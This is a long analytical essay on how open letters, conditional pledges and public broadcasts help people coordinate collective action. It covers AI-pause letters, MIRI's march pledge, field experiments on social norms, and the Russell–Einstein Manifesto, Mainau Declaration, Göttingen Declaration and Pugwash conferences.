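The prospect of personal harm makes a signature a better predictor of action only if it is a stronger deterrent to people who will not act than to people who will. The risk of reprisal can have this effect. An employee who plans to walk out will come to her employer's attention anyway, so signing adds little to her risk, while one who plans to stay at her desk could easily avoid the risk by not signing. Technology companies have dismissed some signers of open letters.

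Signing with a real name exposes the signer to this risk and lets colleagues check later whether she did what she said. Anonymous signatures, like some of those on a 2026 statement about AI development, protect signers, but readers learn much less from them about whether the signers will act. An organiser who verifies each signer's job can still confirm that they are employees, but nobody else can hold them to what they signed.

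It is easy to check whether signers kept a promise to stop work on a certain date, but a letter that only expresses concern gives them no promise to break. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement warning that AI poses a severe risk to humanity, but the statement did not commit them to a pause. PauseAI (2026), a campaign group, described a march in London where protesters were still calling on the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a pause in principle, as the head of Google DeepMind had done.

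High costs can also keep people who would act from speaking up. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) used the payoffs from Cooper and colleagues' game but let players choose whether to send a message, and in some sessions charged them to send one.

| Cost of a message | Players who promised the risky option | Players who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 87% |
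| 10 | 24% | 83% |
| 100 | 11% | 76% |
| 300 | 5% | 28% |
| No messages possible | – | 42% |

Even a tiny charge stopped most people from sending messages, but most players still took the risk as long as the charge was less than the 200 points each could gain by coordinating. Blume and colleagues suggest that players could learn from silence, because a partner who chose not to send a worthwhile message presumably expected things to go well without it. When the charge was 300 points, a message was never worth sending, so players could infer nothing from silence.

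This offers organisers of a risky letter only limited reassurance, because the players were in pairs. Blume and colleagues cite other experiments in which larger groups failed to use costly communication that would have helped them.

### Breadth and content

An organiser who wants as many names as possible will remove anything that potential signers might object to. This makes each signature less informative, and can make the total less informative too. Suppose nobody knows whether 10 or 30 percent of the 1,000 engineers would join a walkout. With the same signing rates as before, the general letter gets 630 signatures if 10 percent would join and 690 if 30 percent would, while the specific letter gets 95 and 185 respectively.

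The general letter gets far more signatures but is a worse guide to how many engineers would walk out, because the difference between 630 and 690 is so small. If two-thirds of the engineers who would not join the walkout signed the general letter, instead of 60 percent, it would get 690 signatures even though only 10 percent of all the engineers would join. For the specific letter to mislead observers in the same way, the share of non-joiners who signed it would have to triple, from 5 to 15 percent.

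The letter with 660 names could still be better for other purposes. If most engineers wrongly believe that few colleagues share their concern, seeing 660 names would correct that belief. A legislator may also care more about how widespread a concern is than about who would stop work over it.

Marches involve the same choice. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a march for a conditional pause in AI development will draw people who care about data centres' water use, people who never use AI and people worried about child suicide. They would make the march larger, but the turnout would not show how many people wanted the pause.

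However, a specific demand sometimes attracts people. The novelist Robin Sloan joined a march in San Francisco in July 2026 because he admired the precision of its demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), he writes that he would not have joined a march organised around a vague idea that AI is bad.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if enough others promise the same, so people do not have to choose between keeping quiet and going first. Suppose Ana tells a trusted organiser that she will sign a public letter if at least five of her colleagues do. The organiser keeps the names secret until six people have agreed, then publishes them all at once. Ana's payoff is 1 if enough people agree and 0 if they do not. She no longer risks the loss from failure, L, so she can agree even if she thinks success is unlikely.

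The physicist Max Tegmark offered to collect conditional signatures from AI company employees for a 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he invites anyone worried about a backlash to email him that they will sign if some number of others from their company do, such as five or ten. Farrell and Rabin point out that a mediator can promise to reveal one person's information only if another's answer makes it safe, which may be impossible in ordinary conversation. The employees still have to trust the mediator, since a leak would show their employer who was willing to sign but too worried to do so openly.

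A conditional signature takes effect as soon as the organiser publishes it. A conditional promise to act later is weaker, because people have to decide again when the time comes. If Ana promises to walk out once enough colleagues have promised too, she still has to judge how likely enough of them are to keep their word, and L matters again. The pledge helps only if it makes people more likely to act, as the promises in Charness's stag hunt did.

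The march that Sloan joined demanded that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing work on frontier models if every other major company credibly does the same. Such promises could help if the companies would all prefer a joint pause to a race. If they are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, they may break their promises, as most people did in Charness's experiment. They would then need a way to check on each other, and to resume work if one of them cheated. The condition also lets any company block the pause, since a single refusal releases all the others.

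### The pledge to march on Washington

A larger conditional pledge comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning the development of superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, and will otherwise put their effort into other strategies. They aim to give at least a month's notice. They argue that a large march can be powerful but a small one can send the wrong message. MIRI tells potential marchers that, because of the condition, "you can be sure your presence will count".

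The page's designer explained in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*, posted around February 2026, that a march of 100,000 would show people who speak out about the danger that they represent many others. At the time of the post, 711 people had pledged, and the designer hoped to pass 1,000, which seemed the minimum at which visitors might start to believe the march could happen. By the end of May, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1 percent of the target, and another 1,896 had signed up to be notified. At that pace, reaching 100,000 would take most of a century, although campaigns can grow suddenly when something draws public attention to them.

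Readers of the post raised several reasons for not pledging. One agreed with the general direction but not with the organisers' belief, stated on the page, that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. That reader put the chance below 50 percent. Another also disagreed with the claim and had pledged anyway, but expected the claim to put others off. A third objected to promising to attend on an unknown date. The designer replied that most people who pledge probably mean something less than a firm promise. If so, 100,000 pledges might produce a much smaller march, and people who wanted to join only one that large would have reason to stay at home.

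They also argued about the threshold. One reader suggested starting with 10,000, since a successful march could attract more people to the next one. The designer thought a march that size would take about as much work as one of 100,000 and would mean asking famous supporters for favours twice. Another reader was willing to fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but probably not for one of 10,000. For people like that, a march with a lower target would be more likely to succeed but less worth joining.

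When few people turn up to an ordinary march, many others may have stayed away because they expected a small crowd. That fear cannot explain why this conditional pledge has not met its target, because nobody has to march unless the target is met. Some people may not bother to pledge if they think the target is out of reach, but others could be unaware of the pledge, object to its wording or not want to march. The designer's account says that MIRI had not yet pushed hard for the march, which suggests that lack of publicity is an important reason.

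The pledge also cannot be compared directly with the 2025 statement on superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatures according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Signing the statement required only agreement, while the march might require a trip across the country at a month's notice. Far fewer people probably saw the pledge, too, so the difference in signatures does not show that only one in fifty of the statement's signers would march.

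Officials in Washington are unlikely to look into any of this. The condition prevents a small march, but the page's counter still shows how few people have pledged, and a visitor who sees it may conclude that pledging is pointless. The organisers could avoid this by hiding the count until it reached a respectable figure, much as Tegmark's offer keeps unmet conditions private, but then early supporters could not use it to show others that the campaign was growing. The page also sets no deadline, and the organisers say reaching the target might take months or years. This means they never have to announce that the pledge has failed, but it also gives visitors no particular reason to pledge this week.

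## Field studies of broadcasts, protests and corrected beliefs

The organisers of the Washington march assume that people will be more willing to travel if they expect a crowd. To test this outside the laboratory, researchers have to vary how publicly they deliver the same message, or change what people expect of each other without changing anything else. Few field studies do either cleanly.

### A soap opera over a loudspeaker

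In 2013 a loudspeaker on top of the town hall in San Bartolomé Quialana, an indigenous community of about 2,500 people in Mexico, broadcast a soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. The broadcast was part of an experiment, in partnership with UNESCO, on changing attitudes to violence against women. Hills kept the sound from carrying clearly to some areas of the town, so the research team could compare people who heard the story in public with people who heard it in private.

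The team gave the soap opera on CD to randomly chosen households beyond the loudspeaker's reach and hinted that nobody else had it. Among the households within reach, the team invited a random selection to listen together in a cafeteria beside the town hall, while the rest could listen from home. Interviewers surveyed 340 people in 200 households over the next few days.

People invited to the cafeteria rated the community's disapproval of violence about 0.65 standard deviations higher than people who got the CD. They were also 20 percentage points more likely to say they would intervene or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife, and 20 points more likely to sign a petition for a support group. The CD had no detectable effect. People who could hear the loudspeaker but had no invitation also came to see violence as less acceptable to others, but there was less evidence that their own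 attitudes and actions changed.

Only about one in four of the invited households went to the cafeteria, so the meeting can hardly explain the whole effect. Many of the others seem to have listened from home, and the invitation had told them that their neighbours would be listening too. People with the CD heard that the citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong, but they heard it in a drama and had little reason to think that anyone else had heard it.

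The main weakness is that the hills determined whether a household could get a CD or an invitation. Only the choice of households within each area was random. Households in the two areas had similar recorded characteristics, and the results held among those within 300 metres of the town hall, but the areas could still have differed in other ways. Neighbours could also discuss the story afterwards, and people may have learned what to say to an interviewer without changing how they behaved at home.

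However, people with an invitation became more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. The broadcast may have made it public both that people disapproved of violence and that violence was common.

### Messages to voters

Voters who want to remove a bad politician have a coordination problem if each thinks a protest vote is wasted unless others cast one too. Gottlieb (2012), in *Does raising voter expectations improve accountability?*, studied this in 95 localities in Mali, where some voters received information about what their government could do for them. In survey experiments with 5,560 people, those in villages that received the information were more likely to say they would vote on performance and punish poor performers. They also coordinated their votes better, and the information worked better when a majority of villages received it. Behaviour at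 town hall meetings also supported the survey findings.

This is what one would expect if voters care about what people in other villages know. But wider coverage also gives people more chances to rehear and discuss the information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of publicity. Gottlieb (2014), in *Why women participate less in civic activity*, found that a civics course in Mali increased civic activity among men but reduced it among women. The course drew attention to civic activity in places where women were traditionally unwelcome in public life, which made it harder for them to take part.

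*Coordinating Voters against Criminal Politicians* (George, Gupta and Neggers, 2018) reports an experiment in India that more directly varied what voters knew about each other. Before the 2017 state election in Uttar Pradesh, the researchers sent voice and text messages to about 450,000 phone subscribers. Most of the messages listed the criminal charges against local candidates. In some villages, the researchers also told recipients that many other people in the area had received the same message.

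This sentence goes further than the extra line in the messages from Ana's consultant because it states that others received the same message, including the sentence itself. If voters believe it, private texts can come close to creating common knowledge.

Votes for candidates with murder-related charges fell by 7.7 percent, and votes for candidates with no charges rose by 6.7 percent. The changes were larger and statistically clearer where the message included a sentence mentioning other recipients. This doesn't prove that the extra sentence made a difference, because one effect can be statistically significant and another insignificant even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

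In a later paper on the same election, *Learning, Salience, and Voting*, George, Neggers and Gupta (2026) report that candidates with no charges gained 3.4 percent more votes and those with charges lost 2.7 percent. They found no change in turnout, although the 2018 paper had reported a rise of 1.6 percent. They write that the 2017 experiment cannot separate the possible mechanisms. Based on a second experiment, with 3,700 voters in 2022, they emphasise that the messages corrected voters' beliefs and drew their attention to crime. The case for coordination in this election therefore looks weaker than it did in 2018.

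### Correcting beliefs in private

Although private messages failed in Quialana, a different kind of private information changed men's behavior in Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in their group agreed, a case of pluralistic ignorance.

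Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw their group's actual answers on their own screens. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for women. Of the men who had not seen the answers, 23 percent chose the service. Seeing the answers raised this share by 9 percentage points, and the increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

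In phone calls three to five months later, 16 percent of the men who had received the information said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the men who had not. For job interviews, the figures were 6 percent and 1 percent. The study was too small to detect a change in employment, and the results depend on what husbands reported.

In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. Some first learned that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Among the women who weren't told this, 18 percent chose the mall job and 15 percent turned up for it. The information raised these shares by 15 and 11 percentage points.

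These results are good evidence that second-order beliefs matter. Most of the men already approved of women working, and they learned that other men did too. The results do not show that common knowledge is needed, because nobody announced the figures publicly. A man who saw them on his own phone might suppose that his neighbours still believed most men disapproved. If common knowledge were necessary, he would have had no reason to act differently.

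A husband may have needed to know only what his neighbours would think of him. A neighbour who privately approves of working wives may not think less of him if his wife works, whatever that neighbour believes other people think. A family can also send a woman to a job interview without waiting for other families, while employees planning a walkout need each other to take part.

Surveys of other samples have found the same misperception. In Bursztyn and colleagues' survey of about 1,500 men across the country, 82 percent supported women working outside the home and 92 percent underestimated that support. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimation among male and female students in Riyadh, but found different patterns for questions about effects on the family. These surveys do not test whether correcting the mistake changes behaviour.

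### When the neighbours know too

A neighbour who privately approves of women working might still criticise a woman who works if he thinks everyone else expects him to. People then need to know both what their neighbours privately think and what those neighbours believe others think. Hager, Kazakbaeva and colleagues tested this with 5,201 women in 150 villages in Kyrgyzstan (*Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, 2025).

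Interviewers gave each woman one of two real expert estimates of how many people in the country wanted women to be more active in politics, either 1 in 10 or 7 in 10. They also told about half the women that many of their neighbours had received the same information. A few days later, the research team recorded who came to a village meeting about community grants.

When women were not told that their neighbours had heard the same estimate, the estimates changed what they believed about others but had no significant effect on whether they came. About 19 percent of those who heard the low estimate came. Telling women that their neighbours had heard the estimate too reduced attendance by 3.6 percentage points among those who heard the low one and had no significant effect among those who heard the high one. The gap between the two groups widened by 3 points, but this was not significant at the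 usual 0.05 level (p = 0.098).

So women were less likely to attend when they thought their neighbours had heard that support was low, but no more likely to attend when they thought their neighbours had heard that it was high. Hager and colleagues suggest that women feared punishment, and asked 3,760 women how they would treat a woman who attended such a meeting. When the women imagined that they and their village both opposed political activity by women, they were only about 1 percentage point more likely to say they would punish her, from a rate of well under 1 percent, so the explanation remains tentative.

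The experiment created only shared knowledge, since no woman learned that her neighbours knew she had the estimate. It therefore tests the value of one more level of knowledge, and provides little evidence on whether a public announcement would have worked better.

Hager and colleagues also object that the men in the Saudi experiment took the survey in the same room at the same time, so they may have assumed that everyone saw the same figures. The objection applies less to the recruitment experiment, which did not bring the women together in groups. The Saudi men also learned how people they knew had answered, while the Kyrgyz women heard an expert's guess about a whole country. That difference may explain why private information was enough in Saudi Arabia but not in Kyrgyzstan.

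### When a large crowd keeps people at home

The studies so far suggest that people often become bolder when they learn that others agree with them. But in Hong Kong, students who learned that more of their peers planned to join a protest became less likely to join.

Hong Kong's democracy movement held a march every year on 1 July, the anniversary of the territory's return to China. A week before the 2016 march, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the survey they thought did. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure, 17 percent, and two weeks after it they asked who had gone. The sample consists of the 1,234 students who answered all three surveys.

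| Student's first guess | Learned the true figure | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No | 288 | 3.5% |
| Below 17% | Yes | 585 | 1.4% |
| Above 17% | No | 113 | 0.9% |
| Above 17% | Yes | 248 | 7.3% |

Turnout fell by 2.1 percentage points among students who had guessed too low, though this was significant only at the 10 percent level. It rose by 6.4 points among those who had guessed too high. If students had merely wanted to please the researchers, or had taken high turnout as a sign that the cause was good, turnout should have risen in the first group and fallen in the second.

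However, the finding rests on only 37 marchers, since the percentages in the table correspond to 10, 8, 1 and 18 people. If four of the 113 students in the third row had marched instead of one, the increase among those who had guessed too high would have been 3.7 points instead of 6.4. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, though, because Cantoni and colleagues found similar levels of significance when they checked the results against 10,000 random reassignments of the students.

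The researchers suggest three reasons why expecting a larger march may make people less likely to join. People may leave the work to others if the march seems likely to succeed without them. They may worry about a crackdown, which the students thought more likely at a larger protest. Or they may march partly to show their commitment, which is more impressive when few others march. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had expected had more politically extreme friends than other marchers, which fits the third reason.

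The example of the ten colleagues shows how the first reason works. Suppose that the firm will drop the unsafe product if at least six of them speak, and that Ana benefits from this whether or not she is one of the six. Her decision then matters only if exactly five of the other nine speak. If each speaks independently with probability q, the chance of this is

126 × q⁵ × (1 − q)⁴.

The chance that her speaking is decisive depends on q, the chance that each other person speaks. It is about 2 percent when q is 20 percent, 25 percent when q is 50 percent, and less than 1 percent when q is 90 percent. If the downside of speaking is a tenth as large as the benefit of success to her, she speaks only when q is 50 percent. News that raises q from 20 to 50 percent therefore leads her to speak, but a further rise to 90 percent leads her to stay silent. In the original example, only those who spoke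 shared in the success, so more expected participation always made her more willing to speak.

The students cannot have made exactly this calculation, because about 26,000 people attended the march and the chance that any one of them would be decisive was tiny. But people who loosely follow the same logic, by going where they feel needed, could produce the same pattern. A conditional pledge may have the same problem once it nears its target, because supporters who expect it to succeed anyway may not bother to sign.

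Cantoni and colleagues think crowds are most likely to discourage participation in long-running movements and in places that tolerate some protest, where people who miss one march can join the next. In a single confrontation that will end in either a dictator's fall or the movement's defeat, people may be more willing to join if others do. They note that even at the Hong Kong march, the effect might have reversed if turnout had been different.

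Hager and colleagues cite a 2023 study of political activists in which news of high participation also led people to leave the work to others, though this effect was weaker among those with close ties to other activists. Besides helping to create the common knowledge that Chwe emphasised, close friendships may therefore help a movement because people who would let strangers march in their place may not want to let their friends down.

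The students in the Hong Kong experiment received the figure individually, so the experiment tested the effect of expectations about turnout but not of publicity. A public announcement might have had a smaller effect, because a student who heard that many people were coming could also guess that others who heard it would be tempted to stay at home, and might decide that she was needed after all.

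### Social networks and radio

Researchers can rarely compare a real public event with the same information delivered privately. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin treated Donald Trump's election in 2016 as a public signal about which opinions had become acceptable, but Hager and colleagues point out that the study did not test whether it mattered that the signal was public. Studies of mass media have the same limitation, although they cover far more people than the experiments do.

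In a 2020 paper, Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's largest social network. VK had spread early to cities that happened to be the home towns of its founder's fellow university students. Cities that had more users for this reason had more and larger protests in 2011. VK also seems to have increased support for the government, so it probably did not cause the protests by turning people against the authorities.

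That makes coordination a plausible explanation, but coordination can mean several things. Cantoni and colleagues note that studies of this kind combine the effects of learning when and where a protest will happen, what the state of the world is, and how many others will attend. They say the same of research that found more protest in Africa as mobile phones spread, and of research on Chilean students who became more likely to protest when their peers did. Even if expecting a higher turnout discouraged some Russians, as it did the Hong Kong students, VK could still have increased protests in a city by making them easier to find.

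Radio can also help people coordinate violence. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the station RTLM encouraged attacks on the Tutsi minority. In a 2014 study, David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the signal with villages where hills blocked it. More people took part in the killing where reception was good. Militia violence also increased in neighbouring villages, which suggests that people responded to what others were doing as well as to the broadcasts.

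Someone who heard RTLM call for attacks could expect that his neighbours had heard it too and that he would not act alone. The broadcasts may also have persuaded some listeners to hate or fear Tutsi, or convinced them that the authorities would not punish killers. The comparison between villages cannot separate these effects, because anyone who received the signal was exposed to all of them.

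## The Russell–Einstein Manifesto, the Mainau Declaration and Pugwash

A radio broadcast also led to one of the best-known public statements by scientists. On 23 December 1954, more than six million people heard the philosopher Bertrand Russell warn on the BBC that a war with hydrogen bombs could bring universal death. Russell then looked for eminent scientists to sign a similar warning. He published it in London on 9 July 1955, and six days later a different group of scientists issued a very similar text on an island in Lake Constance. The two groups disagreed mainly about who should sign.

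### Eleven names from both sides

In the broadcast, Russell had suggested that neutral countries investigate the effects of nuclear war. He soon preferred a declaration by a few scientists of different nationalities. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he thought it could succeed only if the signers held different political views. Nobody could easily call Russell a communist, since in the late 1940s he had favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy. His main contact on the communist side was the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel laureate and Communist Party member who led two pro-Soviet organisations, the World Peace Council and the World Federation of Scientific Workers. Joliot-Curie wrote to him after the broadcast, and Russell told *Time* that he particularly valued the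 letter because it came from "a noted Communist".

On 5 April 1955 Russell sent Albert Einstein a draft and a list of 15 possible signers. Einstein, who was very ill, replied on 11 April that he would gladly sign. According to McMaster University's *I am gladly willing to sign your excellent statement*, Russell heard of Einstein's death on a flight to Paris and thought the plan had collapsed, because he had counted on Einstein's name to attract other scientists. He then found Einstein's letter waiting at his hotel.

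Even with Einstein's support, only five of the 15 signed: Joliot-Curie, Max Born, Leopold Infeld, Cecil Powell and Hideki Yukawa. Percy Bridgman, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling and Joseph Rotblat also signed, bringing the total to 11, including Russell and Einstein. Those who did not sign included Niels Bohr, Wolfgang Pauli, Harold Urey, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn and the German chemist Otto Hahn. Hahn wrote in his notebook that he had refused because Russell's appeal leaned to the left. Bohr's reasons are less clear, but in 1950 he had refused to support another appeal against nuclear weapons because it did not demand freedom of information from every country. No Soviet scientist signed, although Russell told reporters that Soviet scientists were sympathetic.

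Einstein's death also prevented changes to the wording. Late on the night before the launch, Joliot-Curie's representative was still asking for changes. Russell replied that he could not alter a text that Einstein had signed, and the two agreed to put the objections in footnotes.

Blitz (2000), in *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism*, calls the Russell–Einstein Manifesto the first joint declaration by Communist and non-Communist scientists against nuclear war. Scientists from both camps had already signed the Stockholm Appeal of 1950, which collected more than half a billion signatures. But Joliot-Curie's peace movement had organised that appeal, so a sceptical reader could take a signature as a sign of sympathy with the Soviet Union. Russell's much shorter list showed readers that a prominent anti-communist and a prominent Communist had agreed on the same words,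 though not how many other scientists agreed or what the Soviet government thought.

The text ended by urging governments "to realize, and to acknowledge publicly" that a world war could not serve their purposes. The request for a public acknowledgement fits Chwe's argument well, because each government might have been preparing for an attack only because it did not know that the other had realised this too. But as with Artemis's promise to hunt stag, a government planning an attack would also have reason to make this acknowledgement.

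### Why Hahn wanted a separate text

Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann, was president of the Max Planck Society, a West German research organisation. In 1953 he had thought protests useless. By early 1955 people were writing to ask him why scientists were silent, and in February he ended a radio talk by calling for a joint appeal. Born was writing to both Hahn and Russell at the time, and had proposed to Russell that a group such as Nobel laureates publish a warning.

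The historian Horst Kant (2002), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, uses Hahn's letters and diaries to show why Hahn would not join Russell. West German politicians could badly damage an opponent by linking him to communism, and Hahn did not want to give them the chance. He decided to use the annual meeting of Nobel laureates at Lindau and to invite only science laureates, partly because he hoped this would keep communist influence out. But Joliot-Curie and Powell were both science laureates, so Hahn left them off the first list of people to approach. Born was willing to let Russell see the draft as long as he did not show it to Powell and others in his group.

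The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wrote the final version and warned against much debate at Lindau, because large groups cannot draft a carefully considered text. All 16 laureates at the meeting signed, although Fritz Lipmann took some persuading. Arthur Compton and Yukawa added their names from elsewhere, bringing the total to 18. The declaration, issued on the island of Mainau on 15 July, conceded that fear of nuclear weapons might be keeping the peace, but called it a delusion to think this could last, according to the extract in *This Day in History*.

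Born, Muller and Yukawa had now signed both the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the Mainau Declaration. Hahn noted that Russell's appeal had roughly the same content as his own, so comparing the two gives some idea of the effect that the political makeup of a list of signatories can have.

Suppose a West German reader thinks a text is equally likely to be an honest warning or Soviet propaganda. If an anti-communist scientist would sign 30 percent of honest warnings but only 3 percent of propaganda, his name raises the odds that the text is honest from even to 10 to 1. If a Communist would sign 90 percent of propaganda but only 45 percent of honest warnings, adding his name halves the odds to 5 to 1. The reader still thinks the text is probably honest, and has learned that someone on the other side agrees with it. A mixed list may therefore be worth the loss of credibility, as long as it has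 anti-communist signers like Russell.

Hahn risked more than readers' trust in the text, because his critics could use his name on a shared list against him personally, even if they thought the warning was honest. A mixed list of signatories can therefore be the most informative kind and also the hardest to recruit for.

The later signatures give some support to this explanation. Hahn's group sent the declaration to the other science laureates after the meeting. The text of Kant's paper gives 51 signatures a year later, but the paper's list contains 52 names, the same number as in the Max Planck Society's *Quote from the Mainau Declaration of 1955*. All eight living laureates who had signed Russell's text, including Joliot-Curie, Powell and Russell, also signed Hahn's. Six laureates on Russell's original list had not signed his text, and four of them signed Hahn's: Hahn, Pauli, Urey and the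 British physiologist Edgar Adrian.

Scientists on the left were thus willing to add their names to the Mainau Declaration, even though its first signatories included no Communists. Several other scientists signed only that declaration. Pauli, Urey and Adrian may have had other reasons for this, such as preferring Hahn's wording. Political tensions had also eased by 1956, when Hahn did his best to bring Joliot-Curie to Lindau.

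The Mainau Declaration nevertheless had less impact. Blitz, following the historian Lawrence Wittner, attributes this to the absence of Einstein's name and of Communist signers. Only the first list of signers lacked Communists, but that was the list newspapers could report in July. Kant gives the more practical reason that Russell had prepared his press campaign better. He also notes that Hahn's group expected the declaration to spread by itself and had not sent it to all the other laureates by the autumn. Because the two campaigns differed in so many ways, the weaker response to Mainau does not show that political balance made Russell's statement succeed.

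### The physicists who refused

Less than two years later, Hahn and some of his colleagues signed a statement that committed them to something. In November 1956, 14 nuclear physicists wrote to the West German defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, about reports that the government might equip the army with atomic weapons. They told him they had learned in private conversations that they were all deeply worried. Like the ten colleagues after the consultant's meeting, they already knew they agreed. At Strauss's request, they did not publish the letter.

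The government seems to have learned from the private warning that it could ignore the scientists. After talking with Hahn, Strauss assured Chancellor Konrad Adenauer that they would do nothing. On 5 April 1957 Adenauer told the press that tactical atomic weapons should be treated like conventional ones. A week later, 18 scientists published the *Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957* (Bopp, Born and colleagues, 1957), which stated that none of them was willing to help produce, test or use atomic weapons. Hahn gave it to the press on a Friday, apparently so that people would read it over the weekend before the government could respond.

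This pledge is much closer to the specific letter in the walkout example than to a general expression of concern. Each signer promised to refuse certain work, whatever the others did, and colleagues could see whether he kept his word. The names also mattered because the Allies had interned six of the 18 in England in 1945 for their part in Germany's wartime uranium project. If West Germany ever wanted to build a bomb, it would have to do so without many of its best nuclear physicists.

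The promise may not have been much of a sacrifice, though. The immediate issue was whether the army would get atomic weapons, and the government had not asked these men to build any. They also wanted to resume research on reactors, and Kant suggests that German scientists had an interest in showing that their aims were peaceful. Strassmann told Hahn that he could sign the refusal without hesitation, but wanted the political passages removed. For several signers, the main risk was a public quarrel with the government they advised.

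Adenauer called five of the 18 to a meeting on 17 April and reported that evening that the affair had been very unpleasant but seemed to be settled. The declaration helped start a large public campaign against nuclear arms, but the 18, who had agreed only on what they would refuse to do, did not stay united. They kept quiet before the September election to avoid seeming partisan. When Weizsäcker published an article in 1958 about living with the bomb, the physicist Max von Laue wanted to stop him speaking for the group, and Hahn disagreed. Born wrote that July that their fight against nuclear weapons for the army looked lost.

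Born, Hahn and Heisenberg also signed Linus Pauling's petition for an international ban on nuclear tests, which went to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of thousands of scientists. Like the general letter in the walkout example, the petition could show how widespread support was, which a statement by 18 Germans could not. But officials could learn little from it about what any signer would do next.

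### From a public call to private meetings

Russell's group began with a public statement and then moved to private discussion, the reverse of the order the Göttingen physicists followed. The Manifesto opened by calling on scientists to "assemble in conference", a proposal that Joliot-Curie had insisted on. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, published in Physics Today, Rotblat recalls that he and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch had already worked out an agenda for such a conference by 1955.

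Joliot-Curie's federation had been trying to organise such a conference since 1951. The physicist Eric Burhop, who approached scientists on its behalf, found wide support but struggled to find a sponsor eminent and impartial enough to take the first step. This looks like a coordination problem in which many people were willing to come but nobody could issue an invitation that both sides would trust. The Manifesto seems to have helped solve it. A preliminary meeting with a Soviet delegation took place in London in August 1955, but the first full conference did not open until July 1957, at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

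The 22 participants in the first Pugwash conference included seven Americans and three or four Soviet scientists, depending on the source. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe the organisation that grew out of the conference as openly elitist. Scientists attended only by invitation and as individuals, and they passed on what they learned to their governments through political contacts. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

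Closed meetings suited people for whom a public signature was too risky. Skobeltsyn had not signed the Manifesto, but he attended the first three conferences. Hahn had refused to sign it. McMaster University's *BRACERS Record Detail for 132337* (2020), a catalogue entry for one of Russell's letters, shows that Russell invited him to Pugwash again soon after the Göttingen declaration. Privacy also gave some protection to the organisers, whom Western critics called communist stooges. They were careful even with the word "peace", which many in the West associated with Soviet propaganda.

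A Soviet scientist's view on inspections could become common knowledge at a Pugwash conference, but only among the people in the room. Each government relied on its own scientists' reports and could not be sure what the other government had been told. If each group had an independent 80 percent chance of getting a faithful report to its leaders, both governments would receive one only 64 percent of the time.

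That could still be useful to advisers. A government needs great confidence before it gives up a weapon, but much less before it raises an idea in negotiations, because it loses little if the other side says no (L is small, in the terms of Ana's example). Formal talks can then make the two sides' positions common knowledge. The scientists also met repeatedly, so they could find out which colleagues had reported Moscow's or Washington's views accurately the last time.

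Private remarks commit nobody, so Western listeners had to guess whether a Soviet delegate was giving his own opinion, testing a proposal for his government or repeating propaganda. Kraft and Sachse note that participants never fully set aside national loyalties, despite Rotblat's claim that they represented "nobody but ourselves". Pugwash still sought some publicity. Its 1958 conference in Austria produced the Vienna Declaration, a six-page public statement of its aims.

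### Did any of this affect arms control?

The strongest claims about Pugwash's influence concern the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. McMaster University's account in *Remember your humanity* credits Pugwash with a "crucial role" in negotiating it, but does not identify any decision that a meeting changed. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth claims more specifically that the conferences produced new ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially on the test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

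The test ban is a difficult case because governments faced many other pressures to agree to one. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and fallout remained a public issue in the following years. Pauling's petition added to the pressure, and the American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev outside the Pugwash network. Even if the scientists brought the ban forward, it is hard to say whether they did so through their public statements or their private conversations.

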